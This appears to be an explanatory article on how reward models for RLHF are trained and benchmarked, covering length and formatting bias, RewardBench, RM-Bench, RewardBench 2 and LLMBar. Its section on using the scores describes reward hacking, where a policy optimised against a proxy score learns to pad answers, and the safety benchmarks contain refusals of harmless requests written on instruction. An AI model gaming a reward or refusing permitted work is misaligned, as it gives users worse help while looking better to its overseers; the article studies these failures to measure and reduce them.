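# Testing whether reward models track quality: length-controlled and adversarially filtered benchmarks

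## What a reward model is and why length misleads it

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single numerical score that should reflect how good the response is. Training a chatbot requires far more judgements than human annotators could supply, so developers collect a limited set of human comparisons, train a reward model on them, and use its scores in place of human judgement to guide the rest of the training. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

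Many reward models score a long answer above a short one that is just as good, and a neatly formatted answer above a plain one. Length and Markdown formatting (headings, bullet points, bold type) are style cues, which are surface features that can raise a score without better content. Researchers have built benchmarks, which are fixed collections of prompts with labelled answers, to find out how much of a score comes from content and how much from style cues.

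### Learning from pairs of answers

The training data consist of preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt and two responses, one labeled better (the chosen response) and the other worse (the rejected response). The labels may come from paid annotators, votes on a website or another language model. They don't include scores, so the reward model is trained to score the chosen response above the rejected one.

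The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. In the form that Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, give it, the probability that the chosen response wins depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

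Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the chosen response, y⁻ the rejected response and r the score. The logistic function σ turns any gap into a number between 0 and 1. The loss for one pair, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

Suppose the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected response 0.5. The gap is 1.5, the probability is σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over all pairs, mostly by widening the gap where the order is right and reversing the order where it is wrong.

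Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same loss as 2.0 and 0.5, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with the score of another response to the same prompt. The formula also doesn't include the reason for a choice. If longer answers tend to win in the data, adding a little to the score of every longer answer lowers the loss, regardless of what the answers say.

The usual measure of success is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. Random scoring would give 50%. Accuracy depends only on which score is higher, so a gap of 0.01 counts as much as a gap of 1.5.

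### What developers do with the scores

In best-of-N sampling, a language model generates N answers to a prompt and the developer's software keeps the one with the highest score. This process does not change the language model.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the language model, which researchers in this setting call the policy. PPO is a reinforcement learning method: the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, describe it as the mainstream approach and mention a simpler relative, GRPO, which drops one of PPO's auxiliary networks. Both pursue an objective of this kind:

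$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The expectation is the average score of the policy's answers. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) term measures how far the policy π has moved from its starting point, π_ref, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) restates the standard result that the best possible policy under this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. If one answer scores 1.5 points higher than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 4.5 when β = 1 and about 20 when β = 0.5. The increase is the same whether the 1.5 points came from a sounder argument or from three extra paragraphs.

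Either use involves searching for high-scoring answers, which tends to turn up answers that score too high for their quality as well as good ones. Researchers call the result reward hacking. It happens because developers want answers that serve the people who asked, but they rely on a proxy, a score that only predicts which of two answers a labeller would have picked.

The labels are imperfect evidence of what people want. A detailed answer that one user likes may strike another as verbose, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, so some prompts may have no single correct preference to learn. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many labels express no settled preference. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from RLHF data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of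 prompts. Judgements of harm may be less consistent than judgements of helpfulness, but the result does mean that a reward model could match its labels closely and still fail to capture what people want.

### Where length bias comes from

Length bias is a preference for longer (or shorter) answers that does not depend on their quality. Part of it is already in the preference labels used to train reward models. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that the longer answer was the chosen one in 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of comparisons in three open preference datasets. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, found that chosen responses were generally longer than rejected ones across 14 common datasets.

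An imbalance of 56 to 63% is mild, but the reward models that Singhal and colleagues trained on these data favored longer answers much more strongly. For each prompt, they drew eight answers and measured the correlation between length and score, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation averaged 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 on the three datasets.

Reward models probably rely on length because it is easy to learn. Singhal and colleagues tracked individual training pairs over several passes through the data and found that the gap between the two responses' scores stayed close to zero for most pairs, so the reward model had learned little from them. Where the gap was large, it mostly agreed with the rule "longer is better", including for pairs where the rule was wrong. A small set of easy pairs that fit this rule may therefore have had an outsized effect.

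Balancing the data does not reliably fix this. When the same researchers balanced each dataset so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, the correlation vanished on the first dataset, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance. On the third, the correlation stayed at 0.62. Li and colleagues used a newer dataset in which chosen answers were shorter on average than rejected ones (623 tokens against 707, a token being a word or part of one). Their standard reward model's scores still correlated with length at 0.53 on RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents both right and wrong answers in short and long versions. They argue that the Bradley-Terry objective itself causes models to pick up such patterns. However, the longer answer may still have won most pairs in their dataset, since a few very long rejected answers could have raised the average.

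Reward models can also score shorter responses higher. Singhal and colleagues also trained one on harmlessness labels, and the correlation between its scores and response length was about −0.3. Refusals are short and usually harmless, so the direction of the bias depends on what the labellers were looking for.

### The 2023 experiment with a length-only reward

Singhal and colleagues changed how researchers interpret gains from RLHF, and much of the later benchmark work responds to their work. They used Llama-7B models and three datasets. WebGPT has 19,600 human-labelled comparisons of long answers to questions, Stack has 100,000 pairs of technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD has 40,000 dialogue pairs generated by instructing a model to be helpful or unhelpful. For each dataset, they trained a reward model, used it to train a policy with PPO, and compared that policy with the starting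 model.

Answers got longer after training in every setting. To measure how much of the rise in score came from length alone, the researchers grouped answers by length into 20-token buckets and compared scores before and after training within each bucket. Any improvement within a bucket could not be due to a shift towards longer answers.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula, 1 − |length/L − 1|, which ignores content and is highest when an answer's length equals the target L. As a further baseline, they sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest.

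| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length before and after PPO (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the score gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model: PPO with reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate: PPO with length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate: longest of eight samples | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length-only reward reproduced nearly all of the gain in win rate. The judges were a simulated panel of language models standing in for human raters, and Singhal and colleagues warn that the panel may favour long answers. That bias probably doesn't fully explain the gain, because on WebGPT and RLCD the longest-of-eight answers (last row of the table) were longer than those of the length-only policy but did little or no better than the starting model. Training for length evidently changed something besides length.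 The researchers suspect the KL term, which discourages padding and repetition and so may leave adding description as the easiest way to lengthen an answer. Without that term, the length-only policy's win rate was just 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

These percentages describe small models from 2023, not current systems. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) also saw scores rise with length when they scored 4,000 outputs with a reward model trained on a different dataset. Wang and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that biases towards length and formatting persist across generations of reward models.

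### Holding quality fixed

A benchmark cannot simply penalise reward models whose scores rise with length, because longer answers are sometimes better. Hu and colleagues split the quality of an answer into desirability (whether it is correct, consistent and civil) and the amount of information it holds. They used GPT-4 as an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to compare answers, and found that detailed answers beat ordinary ones and ordinary ones beat concise ones. But when an answer was pasted three times over, tripling its length without adding information, it lost to the original more often than it won, so the judge was responding to something that usually comes with length.

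How much length improves an answer also depends on the question. A request for an open-ended explanation may deserve several paragraphs, while a question about what makes garlic taste spicy calls for a direct reply. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that uniform corrections reduce accuracy because they ignore this difference. In their tests on WebGPT, two existing methods for suppressing length bias cut a reward model's accuracy from 62% to 59% and 58%. On pairs they classed as length-sensitive, failures rose from 19% to 44% and 45%. The second comparison is weaker than it looks because they sorted the pairs by which answer was longer, so any method that stops rewarding length will do worse where the longer answer is preferred. Overall accuracy may also have fallen partly because favoring longer answers happened to work on this dataset.

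A cleaner test is to change an answer's length while keeping its quality fixed, and see whether the score changes. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) frame this as a counterfactual, asking how the reward would change if the same content were expressed more concisely. They accept a higher score for the longer answer if its content is better, and treat it as a sign of length bias if its content is the same or worse. One can check a single judgement by shortening the winning answer without altering its meaning and seeing whether it now loses, which would show that it had won because of its length.

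It is hard to change an answer's length "without altering its meaning". Kim and colleagues stress that longer natural text tends to contain more content. Cutting an answer by half usually removes some of that content. Every benchmark of this kind therefore depends on how well its makers kept quality constant while changing the style.

### Three claims behind one score

People take a good benchmark score to support at least three different claims about a reward model, and each needs its own evidence.

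The most basic claim about a reward model is that it detects better content. Accuracy on ordinary preference pairs is poor evidence for this because, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes, ranking only by length would get every pair right where the chosen answer is longer. Better evidence comes from pairs in which length and formatting are equal or favour the worse answer.

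A stronger claim is that the model ignores style cues. A reward model that judged quality perfectly but added one point per 100 words would never err among answers of equal length. It would still pick the wrong answer if the better one led by 1.5 points in quality but was 200 words shorter, because the longer answer would gain two points for length. A model that gave every response the same score would ignore style completely but be useless. Removing the effect of length from the score can also leave a bias against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports this kind of overcorrection in a recent reward model.

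The most important claim in practice is that a reward model's scores stay reliable when a policy is optimised against them. A fixed test set cannot guarantee this, because its answers come from one distribution and a trained policy soon produces answers from another. Pairwise accuracy also measures only the order of scores, while PPO depends on their size, so two reward models that rank every pair alike can produce different policies. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed test distribution can distinguish a successful bias correction from an overcorrection or from one that merely moves the bias to another feature, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. The proof limits what a benchmark can guarantee, but it does not show how often good benchmark scores accompany good policies in practice.

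They also produced such a shift in an experiment. Using GRPO and a published reward model, they trained a three-billion-parameter policy and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens. Answers became shorter but also more confident in tone. Accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions and held steady on a multiple-choice test. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the shift. Detecting such a shift requires answers from the optimised policy and measurements of features other than the one being corrected. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on bias correction, and none reported enough of this evidence to establish that the correction had succeeded.

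## Building answer pairs that differ in quality

To test whether a reward model detects better content, researchers need pairs in which they already know which answer is better. Human preference data don't reliably provide such pairs, because annotators often disagree. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, put the ceiling on older preference test sets at 60 to 70% accuracy for this reason, so a reward model that scores 65% may be making many mistakes or doing about as well as possible. Benchmark makers therefore build pairs around a checkable difference, such as a bug, a false statement or an answer to the wrong question. It is difficult to make one answer worse without also making it look different.

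### A strong model's answer against a weak model's

The easiest method is to give the same prompt to a strong language model and a weak one, and label the strong model's answer as the chosen response. RewardBench, the first benchmark for reward models, builds most of its ordinary chat pairs this way. Their prompts come from AlpacaEval, an older test that ranks models by how often their answers beat a baseline's. In one subset of 100 pairs, GPT-4 Turbo (win rate 97.7%) wrote every chosen response and Alpaca 7B (26.5%) wrote every rejected one. The gap between these models is so wide that the labels are probably right even without checking the answers.

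The drawback is that anyone who can tell which model wrote each answer also knows the label. Lambert and colleagues print a pair about chocolate chip cookies, which they removed because both recipes contained errors. GPT-4 Turbo's answer has a bulleted list of ingredients, ten numbered steps and a closing note on texture. Alpaca's is a single paragraph that calls for 16 chocolate chips. A reward model could pick GPT-4 Turbo's answer by its layout alone. If it did the same for every pair in the subset, it could score 100%, the same as a reward model that checked every fact.

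*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection to RewardBench and similar benchmarks. There is some evidence that which model wrote an answer affects its score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) collected eight language models' answers to 977 prompts and ran many reward models on them. Reward models built from a Llama model ranked Llama's answers higher than other reward models did, and the same was true of two other model families. The effect was slight, but it remained among reward models with the same training data.

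Lambert and colleagues controlled for length in one subset of 95 pairs. They chose two models whose answers were similar in average length but far apart in quality: Llama 2 Chat 70B (1,790 characters, win rate 92.7%) and Guanaco 13B (1,774 characters, 52.6%). This keeps either model from having a general advantage in length, but it doesn't match the lengths of the two answers within each pair. Knowing which model wrote an answer is also still enough to know its label.

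The rest of RewardBench uses a mixture of methods:

| Section | Subset | Pairs | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | AlpacaEval Easy | 100 | GPT-4 Turbo | Alpaca 7B |
| | AlpacaEval Length | 95 | Llama 2 Chat 70B | Guanaco 13B |
| | AlpacaEval Hard | 95 | Tülu 2 DPO 70B | Davinci-003 |
| | MT-Bench Easy and Medium | 68 | GPT-4 rating of 9 or 10 | GPT-4 rating of 1 to 5 |
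| Chat Hard | MT-Bench Hard | 37 | GPT-4 rating of 7 or 8 | GPT-4 rating of 5 or 6 |
| | LLMBar, partly trick questions | 419 | Follows the instruction | Does not follow it |
| Safety | Four subsets of harmful requests | 490 | Refusal or harmless reply | Harmful reply |
| | Harmless requests that sound alarming | 250 | Helpful reply | Refusal |
| Reasoning | Maths | 447 | Human reference solution | Wrong solution from a GPT-4 variant |
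| | Code in six programming languages | 984 | Working code | Code with a bug |

The pairs in the table add up to 2,985, although the paper's text gives 2,958. The AlpacaEval pairs make up 81% of the Chat section but only about a tenth of the benchmark, so the objection applies to less of RewardBench than Liu and colleagues imply. In the code pairs, the two answers often differ by one or two tokens, so style can have almost no effect.

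The maths pairs have a similar problem to the chat pairs, because people wrote the right answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones. Some reward models scored as low as 35% on the Reasoning section, well below chance, so they consistently favoured some feature of the wrong answers. They may have favoured machine-written solutions. On the Chat section, 18 of the 20 best open models scored above 90%, but the scores alone don't show whether these models judge chat well or the pairs are too easy.

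### One model writes both answers

RM-Bench covers the same areas (chat, code, maths and safety), but OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote nearly all the answers, both right and wrong, so a reward model can no longer pick the right answer by recognising which model wrote it.

For chat, Liu and colleagues kept 519 AlpacaEval prompts that depend on facts about the world and dropped 286 that don't, such as "How are you feeling today?" GPT-4o answered each remaining prompt, then inserted factual errors into its answer. Human annotators checked that the original was correct and that the altered version contained an error, and the researchers dropped any prompt that failed either check. The 2024 preprint gives the number of surviving chat items as 183 in its text (35% of the 519 prompts) and 129 in its table (25%).

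The code and maths pairs use GPT-4o's own mistakes rather than planted errors. GPT-4o answered each prompt several times, with some randomness in the sampling. The researchers checked the code with unit tests (small programs that run the code and check its output) and the maths against an answer key, then kept one right answer and one wrong one. Prompts that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong yielded no pair. Of 984 coding prompts, 228 remained. In the preprint, Liu and colleagues report only 447 source prompts for the 529 items in the maths set, and they do not explain the discrepancy.

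One coding task asks for a function that rounds a number to the nearest integer and rounds halves away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15. The right answer handles halves separately. The wrong answer uses Python's built-in rounding function and incorrectly states that it rounds halves away from zero, when it actually rounds 14.5 to 14. The two answers have similar introductions and code, so a reward model can reliably score the right one higher only if it has learned how Python rounds or can infer it.

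The safety domain has 157 harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game, and 284 harmful prompts. For each harmless prompt, GPT-4o wrote a helpful answer and, when instructed to be overcautious, a refusal. For the harmful prompts, the refusal is the chosen response. GPT-4o wrote these refusals, but an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote the harmful answers, so the two responses again come from different models.

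Liu and colleagues introduce the benchmark with a question about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box counts as both alive and dead until someone looks. They ran a published reward model, URM-LLaMa-3-8B, on three answers:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct: the cat illustrates quantum superposition | 4.48 |
| Wrong: the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" | 4.47 |
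| Wrong: the second answer plus a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics | 4.66 |

The one-word error lowered the score by 0.01 points, and the extra clause raised it by 0.19. Under pairwise accuracy, the first comparison would count as a full success. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry model, however, the correct answer would beat the one-word error only slightly more than half the time and would lose to the longer wrong answer about 54% of the time. The added clause is true, so it may deserve some credit, but hardly enough to outweigh getting the main point wrong. The researchers chose this single example to make their case. RM-Bench tests the same thing systematically, with a short, a long and a Markdown version of every answer.

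### Six domains, six procedures

RewardBench 2, from the same institute as the first version, has 1,865 prompts. Most come with one chosen response and three rejected ones. Malik and colleagues used answers from 20 language models, along with some by human writers, and chose a different procedure for each domain:

| Domain | Prompts | Source of prompts | Source of wrong answers | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
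| Factuality | 475 | Real user chats | Ordinary mistakes, and mistakes made on instruction | Two LLM judges must agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Real user chats, with an added constraint | Failures to meet the constraint | A program tests the constraint, and people check overall quality |
| Maths | 183 | Real user chats | Ordinary mistakes | Majority vote, then a person checks every item |
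| Safety | 450 | CoCoNot, a public dataset | Improper replies, some made on instruction | GPT-4o applies a rubric, then a person checks every item |
| Focus | 495 | Real user chats | Answers to a slightly different question | People check the method, not each item |
| Ties | 102 | The researchers | Wrong answers beside several right ones | People check by hand |

In the Factuality domain, GPT-4o first labeled answers as accurate or inaccurate. The researchers assembled sets of four from these, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the most accurate answer in each set. The researchers then discarded the sets on which the two judges disagreed, about 30% of the total.

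Instruction following needed different treatment because an answer can follow a constraint but be poor otherwise, or the reverse. For one prompt, the answer must give the root meaning of "politics" and end every sentence with an emoji. A poor explanation with all its emojis isn't clearly better or worse than a good one without them. Malik and colleagues avoided this problem by taking all four answers from the same model, so that their general quality would be similar. They also dropped the strictest constraints, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, because these made the answers worse.

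For maths, several models answered each prompt five times, and the most common result became the provisional correct answer. A small language model then marked each answer against that result. People also checked all 183 items, because users phrase questions loosely and differences in units or rounding can make a right answer look wrong.

The Focus domain uses a method from LLMBar, an earlier test of LLM judges. A language model slightly rewrites the user's question, and answers to the new question become the rejected responses to the original. For example, one user asked for arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The rejected responses discuss its effects on international relations, its environmental impact and American public opinion. These responses may be well written and accurate, but they don't answer the user's question.

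Ties consists of questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without scoring red much higher than green.

### Why the prompts need to be new

A reward model can also score well because its training data included the test prompts. The first RewardBench is vulnerable to this because most of its prompts came from public datasets, many of which RM-Bench also used. The developers of the Skywork reward models removed 4,957 pairs from their training data because they overlapped with RewardBench, about 6% of a collection that Malik and colleagues put at 80,000 pairs. One can't tell from the overlap alone how much it had raised the models' scores, if at all.

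Malik and colleagues found a less direct sign of the same problem. The reward models they trained scored consistently across the two versions of RewardBench, but other developers' models were less consistent. They suggest that other developers may have tuned their models to the first version. But those models also differ from one another in more ways than the team's own do, which could make their scores less consistent even without tuning.

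Old prompts cause a second problem when researchers try to show that a benchmark predicts performance in use. RM-Bench takes its maths prompts from the MATH dataset and its coding prompts from an extension of the HumanEval dataset. To check that RM-Bench scores matter in practice, Liu and colleagues used reward models to choose among a policy's answers to MATH and HumanEval problems. A reward model that happens to be good at these problems would do well on both the benchmark and this check, even if it handled new problems badly.

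About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are unreleased messages from people who agreed to share their chats with a language model. Malik and colleagues compared the prompts with 20 widely used evaluations and found no overlap. Real messages also have a vagueness and odd phrasing that exam questions lack. Developers can train on the prompts once the benchmark is public, so the protection against contamination is temporary. It never covered the Safety domain, whose prompts came from a public dataset.

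### How reliable the labels are

The most reliable labels come from tasks with an objective check. A unit test returns the same result every time, and its results aren't affected by headings or a confident tone. It can still miss a bug it wasn't designed to catch, and an answer key is used to check only the final result, so a correct number reached by faulty reasoning counts as right.

Most chatbot questions have no such check, so the benchmarks rely on human readers. RewardBench's checkers were told to discard pairs in which both answers were wrong, but never to skip a pair because the choice was hard, since that would leave only easy ones. They removed about 10% of the answers from MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with answers rated by GPT-4. The 37 pairs left in its hardest subset mostly differed in style, such as length, and the checkers accepted GPT-4's ranking as long as there was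 some reason for it. Some of these labels may therefore reflect the style preferences that later benchmarks try to exclude.

LLM judges are cheaper than human readers but less independent than they look. In RewardBench 2's Factuality domain, GPT-4o judged a pool of answers that included its own. Requiring a second judge from another company to agree reduces the risk of favouritism, but it doesn't catch factual errors that both judges share. People only spot-checked the results. The agreement requirement also probably removes some of the most useful items, because strong models are most likely to disagree about subtle errors.

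A pair can also fail as a test when both labels are right. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, turned several existing datasets on ethics and social bias into answer pairs. For one set of everyday moral judgements, they paired neighbouring entries with opposite labels, and about half the pairs joined unrelated texts. They then tested properly matched pairs with two prompts, keeping the texts and labels the same. One 70-billion-parameter reward model chose the morally acceptable text 39.4% of the time when the prompt was a fixed, general question and 99.6% when it contained an instruction. The prompt therefore has to make clear what counts as a better answer.

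### Planted errors and natural ones

Planting an error makes the answer easy to label, because the researchers know what they changed. It may also make the test easier. When Malik and colleagues built versions of their Factuality domain from different kinds of wrong answers, reward models did worst on the version with only natural mistakes. They concluded that reward models are good at spotting errors that a model was told to make. One wrong answer about cricket includes a made-up "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting a six, which most people who know the game would notice. The final domain includes both kinds of error because natural mistakes alone would have left too few items.

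RM-Bench's chat errors may have the same weakness. A single swapped word is harder to notice than an invented rule, but GPT-4o still selected where to put the error, and these inserted errors may not resemble the mistakes language models make in ordinary answers.

Natural mistakes are also biased, because they depend on which model made them. RM-Bench's coding pairs cover only problems that GPT-4o sometimes solved and sometimes failed in 2024. RewardBench 2 has three wrong answers that classify a triangle with angles of 27°, 73° and 80° as obtuse, two of which contain the claim that 80° is greater than 90°. A newer model would probably make fewer such mistakes and more that are harder to spot. A reward model that catches the old mistakes may not catch the new ones, so a benchmark's natural mistakes need replacing as models improve.

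### Style differences that remain

Using one model for both answers removes the clearest clue to the label, but the answers can still differ in other ways. In RM-Bench's chat domain, the long plain-text versions average 351 tokens for chosen responses and 406 for rejected ones. The Markdown versions average 423 and 489. The rejected response is therefore about 16% longer even when both are in the same one of these styles, which slightly disadvantages reward models that favour length. The short versions average 40 tokens each, and in maths and code the averages for chosen and rejected responses are within about 3% of each other.

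The longer versions can also differ in content. In the long version of the Schrödinger's cat pair, the correct answer mentions that Schrödinger was Austrian and devised the experiment in 1935, but the wrong one omits both facts. A reward model might score the correct answer higher because of this extra detail, without detecting the error about entanglement.

The safety figures are harder to interpret. Chosen and rejected responses have similar average lengths, but the chosen response is a refusal in one part of the domain and a full answer in the other. If refusals are usually shorter, the two parts have opposite length gaps that partly cancel out in the average.

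RewardBench 2 mostly compares answers written by different models instead of a single one. In the Factuality domain, any of nine models may have written the right answer or the wrong ones. Malik and colleagues also tried taking all four answers from the same model and found no clear difference in difficulty. Reward models' scores under the two arrangements correlated above 0.85. Which model wrote an answer therefore seems to matter little in this domain, although stronger models presumably still wrote more of the accurate answers. The paper describes no step that matches answers for length or formatting.

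Which model wrote an answer is most likely to matter in the safety domain. Most recent language models correctly refused the harmful prompts, so Malik and colleagues had to add small, old and deliberately unsafe models to get enough bad answers. Many of the rejected answers probably come from these weaker models, and a reward model may be able to recognise their style, as it could recognise Alpaca's in the first RewardBench.

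## Selecting pairs on which surface cues mislead

Even when one answer contains a checkable error, the better answer often looks better too. Some benchmark makers therefore use adversarial filtering, in which they collect more pairs than they need and keep only the difficult ones. They keep either pairs that mislead existing evaluators or pairs in which surface cues favour the worse answer, and the meaning of a score depends on which rule they used.

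### How LLMBar selects its pairs

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs for testing LLM judges. One answer in each pair follows the instruction and the other doesn't. The Natural subset has 100 pairs from existing preference datasets. The researchers rewrote or dropped pairs in which the choice was a matter of taste. In one such pair, the instruction was to write a yes-or-no question, and the answers were "Did you have lunch today?" and "Did you attend the meeting?"

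In the 319 Adversarial pairs, the rejected response fails the instruction but often looks better than the chosen one. Zeng and colleagues obtained these polished failures in four ways:

| Subset | Pairs | Source of the rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbor | 134 | An existing answer to a similar instruction |
| GPTInst | 92 | ChatGPT's answer to an instruction that GPT-4 had altered |
| GPTOut | 47 | GPT-4, told to write an answer that looks right but doesn't help |
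| Manual | 46 | The researchers themselves |

Neighbor matches an instruction with the most similar one in the same dataset, using a model that measures how close two texts are in meaning. A similarity cut-off excludes instructions that ask for the same thing. The chosen response is a weak seven-billion-parameter Llama model's answer to the original instruction. The rejected response is the dataset's own answer to the similar instruction, written by a stronger model or a person. In RewardBench's chat pairs, the stronger model usually wrote the chosen response, so Neighbor reverses that cue but doesn't remove it.

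In one GPTInst pair, the user asks what "smaller fish to fry" means, and the rejected response fluently explains "bigger fish to fry" instead. GPTOut was harder to build because most of GPT-4's attempts were either correct or obviously wrong. In one that worked, the user asks for a nickname and GPT-4 offers "Nickname". In a Manual pair, the user asks what happened in Catalonia on 1 October 2017. The chosen response is "There was an independence referendum", while the rejected one is a paragraph on the region's culture and politics that doesn't mention the vote.

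The researchers then filtered the candidate pairs with ChatGPT, which judged each pair under four prompts and with the answers in both orders, for a total of eight votes. They dropped any pair for which more than four votes went to the right answer.

Finally, the researchers read the surviving pairs and corrected or discarded the faulty ones. One instruction asked for the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. The intended chosen response, from the weak model, gave 144 instead of the correct 96, and the competing response gave only a general formula. The pair had passed the filter despite the error. The researchers corrected the answer and kept the pair.

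To test the labels, pairs of authors who had not built the dataset judged a sample of 80 items. They agreed with each other on 18 of the 20 Natural items and 57 of the 60 Adversarial ones, or 94% overall. Zeng and colleagues contrast this with 66% and 63% agreement in two earlier datasets of human preferences. Because the authors knew what the benchmark was meant to measure, ordinary annotators might agree less.

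### Accuracy below chance

The 2023 results show how much scores depend on the choice of pairs. Random guessing would score 50%. The last column is the plain average of the four Adversarial subsets.

| Evaluator | Natural | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 93.5% | 64.2% | 76.6% | 76.6% | 75.0% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4, best prompt | 96.0% | 85.4% | 89.7% | 72.3% | 83.7% | 82.8% |
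| ChatGPT, plain prompt | 79.0% | 17.9% | 29.3% | 43.6% | 37.0% | 32.0% |
| Reward model trained on human labels | 70.0% | 38.1% | 30.4% | 51.1% | 32.6% | 38.0% |
| Reward model trained on language-model labels | 68.0% | 17.9% | 20.7% | 59.6% | 26.1% | 31.1% |

ChatGPT scored below chance partly because the researchers had kept the pairs it got wrong. They did not use the two reward models to filter pairs, so those models' low scores are better evidence that evaluators share a preference for polish.

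Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, found the same pattern in four open models trained specifically as judges. All four scored below 50% on every Adversarial subset, with results from 16.5% to 46.8%. One of them, JudgeLM, had come within two points of GPT-4 on the test set built for it (82.4% against 84.2%), which did not reveal the model's reliance on surface cues.

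When Zeng and colleagues added rules telling GPT-4 to prioritize following the instruction, its average on the Adversarial set rose from 73.1% to 80.8%. The average fell to 76.6% when they also asked it to explain its reasoning. They observed that GPT-4 often leaned further towards the polished answer in its written reasoning.

There is little evidence on current judges. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, had five open models vote on LLMBar pairs. The majority was wrong on 37.1% of the Natural and Adversarial pairs combined. With the plain prompt, the GPT-4 of 2023 was wrong on about 24% of the full set. The panel's models gave their verdicts in a single token, without reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest judges of 2026. It shows that a panel can't be relied on to remove a bias its members share. The panel was wrong on 23.8% even of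 the half of its verdicts that Ba and colleagues estimated were safer to trust.

### Keeping pairs in which style and label conflict

A benchmark maker can also select difficult pairs without running any evaluator. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) did this to build Arena-StyleConflict for *BIASREDUCER*, a paper on editing reward models to reduce their biases. They started from about 140,000 human votes between two models' answers and kept English, single-turn exchanges that did not involve code and had a clear winner. From these they sampled 1,000 pairs in which the voter had preferred the shorter answer and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and used at least as much Markdown. They didn't write or rewrite any answers.

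Five published reward models averaged 32.8% on these pairs, with scores from 20.3% to 50.7%. No reward model influenced the selection, so the test doesn't target any one model's mistakes. People had actually compared these answers, whereas many of LLMBar's rejected responses were made to deceive.

Always picking the shorter answer would score 100% on these pairs. After the researchers edited the five models, their average score rose to 50.8%, but a new bias against long answers could produce the same gain. Distinguishing a real improvement from such a bias would also require the pairs that the selection rule discards, in which people preferred the longer answer.

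Selecting against style also makes the labels somewhat less reliable. Suppose that the longer answer is truly better in 60 of 100 pairs, and that 10% of votes go to the worse answer. The shorter answer then wins 36 of the 40 pairs in which it is better and 6 of the 60 in which it is worse. The benchmark keeps only these 42 pairs, and 14% of their labels are wrong, compared with 10% before selection. These rates are illustrative, but the effect occurs whenever the longer answer is better more often than not.

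### Keeping pairs on which two reward models disagree

If two reward models rank nearly every pair the same way, most test pairs don't help show which model is better. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a method, Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competition (PMDC), that looks for the pairs on which two models differ most.

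They drew 1,000 prompts from a pool based on six existing benchmarks, rewritten to be more varied and complex. For each prompt, they collected five answers from a pool of 20 language models. Ten reward models scored every answer, and the researchers rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For reward models A and B and answers a₁ and a₂, the discrepancy is

$$D = \Big|\big[s_A(a_1) - s_A(a_2)\big] - \big[s_B(a_1) - s_B(a_2)\big]\Big|$$

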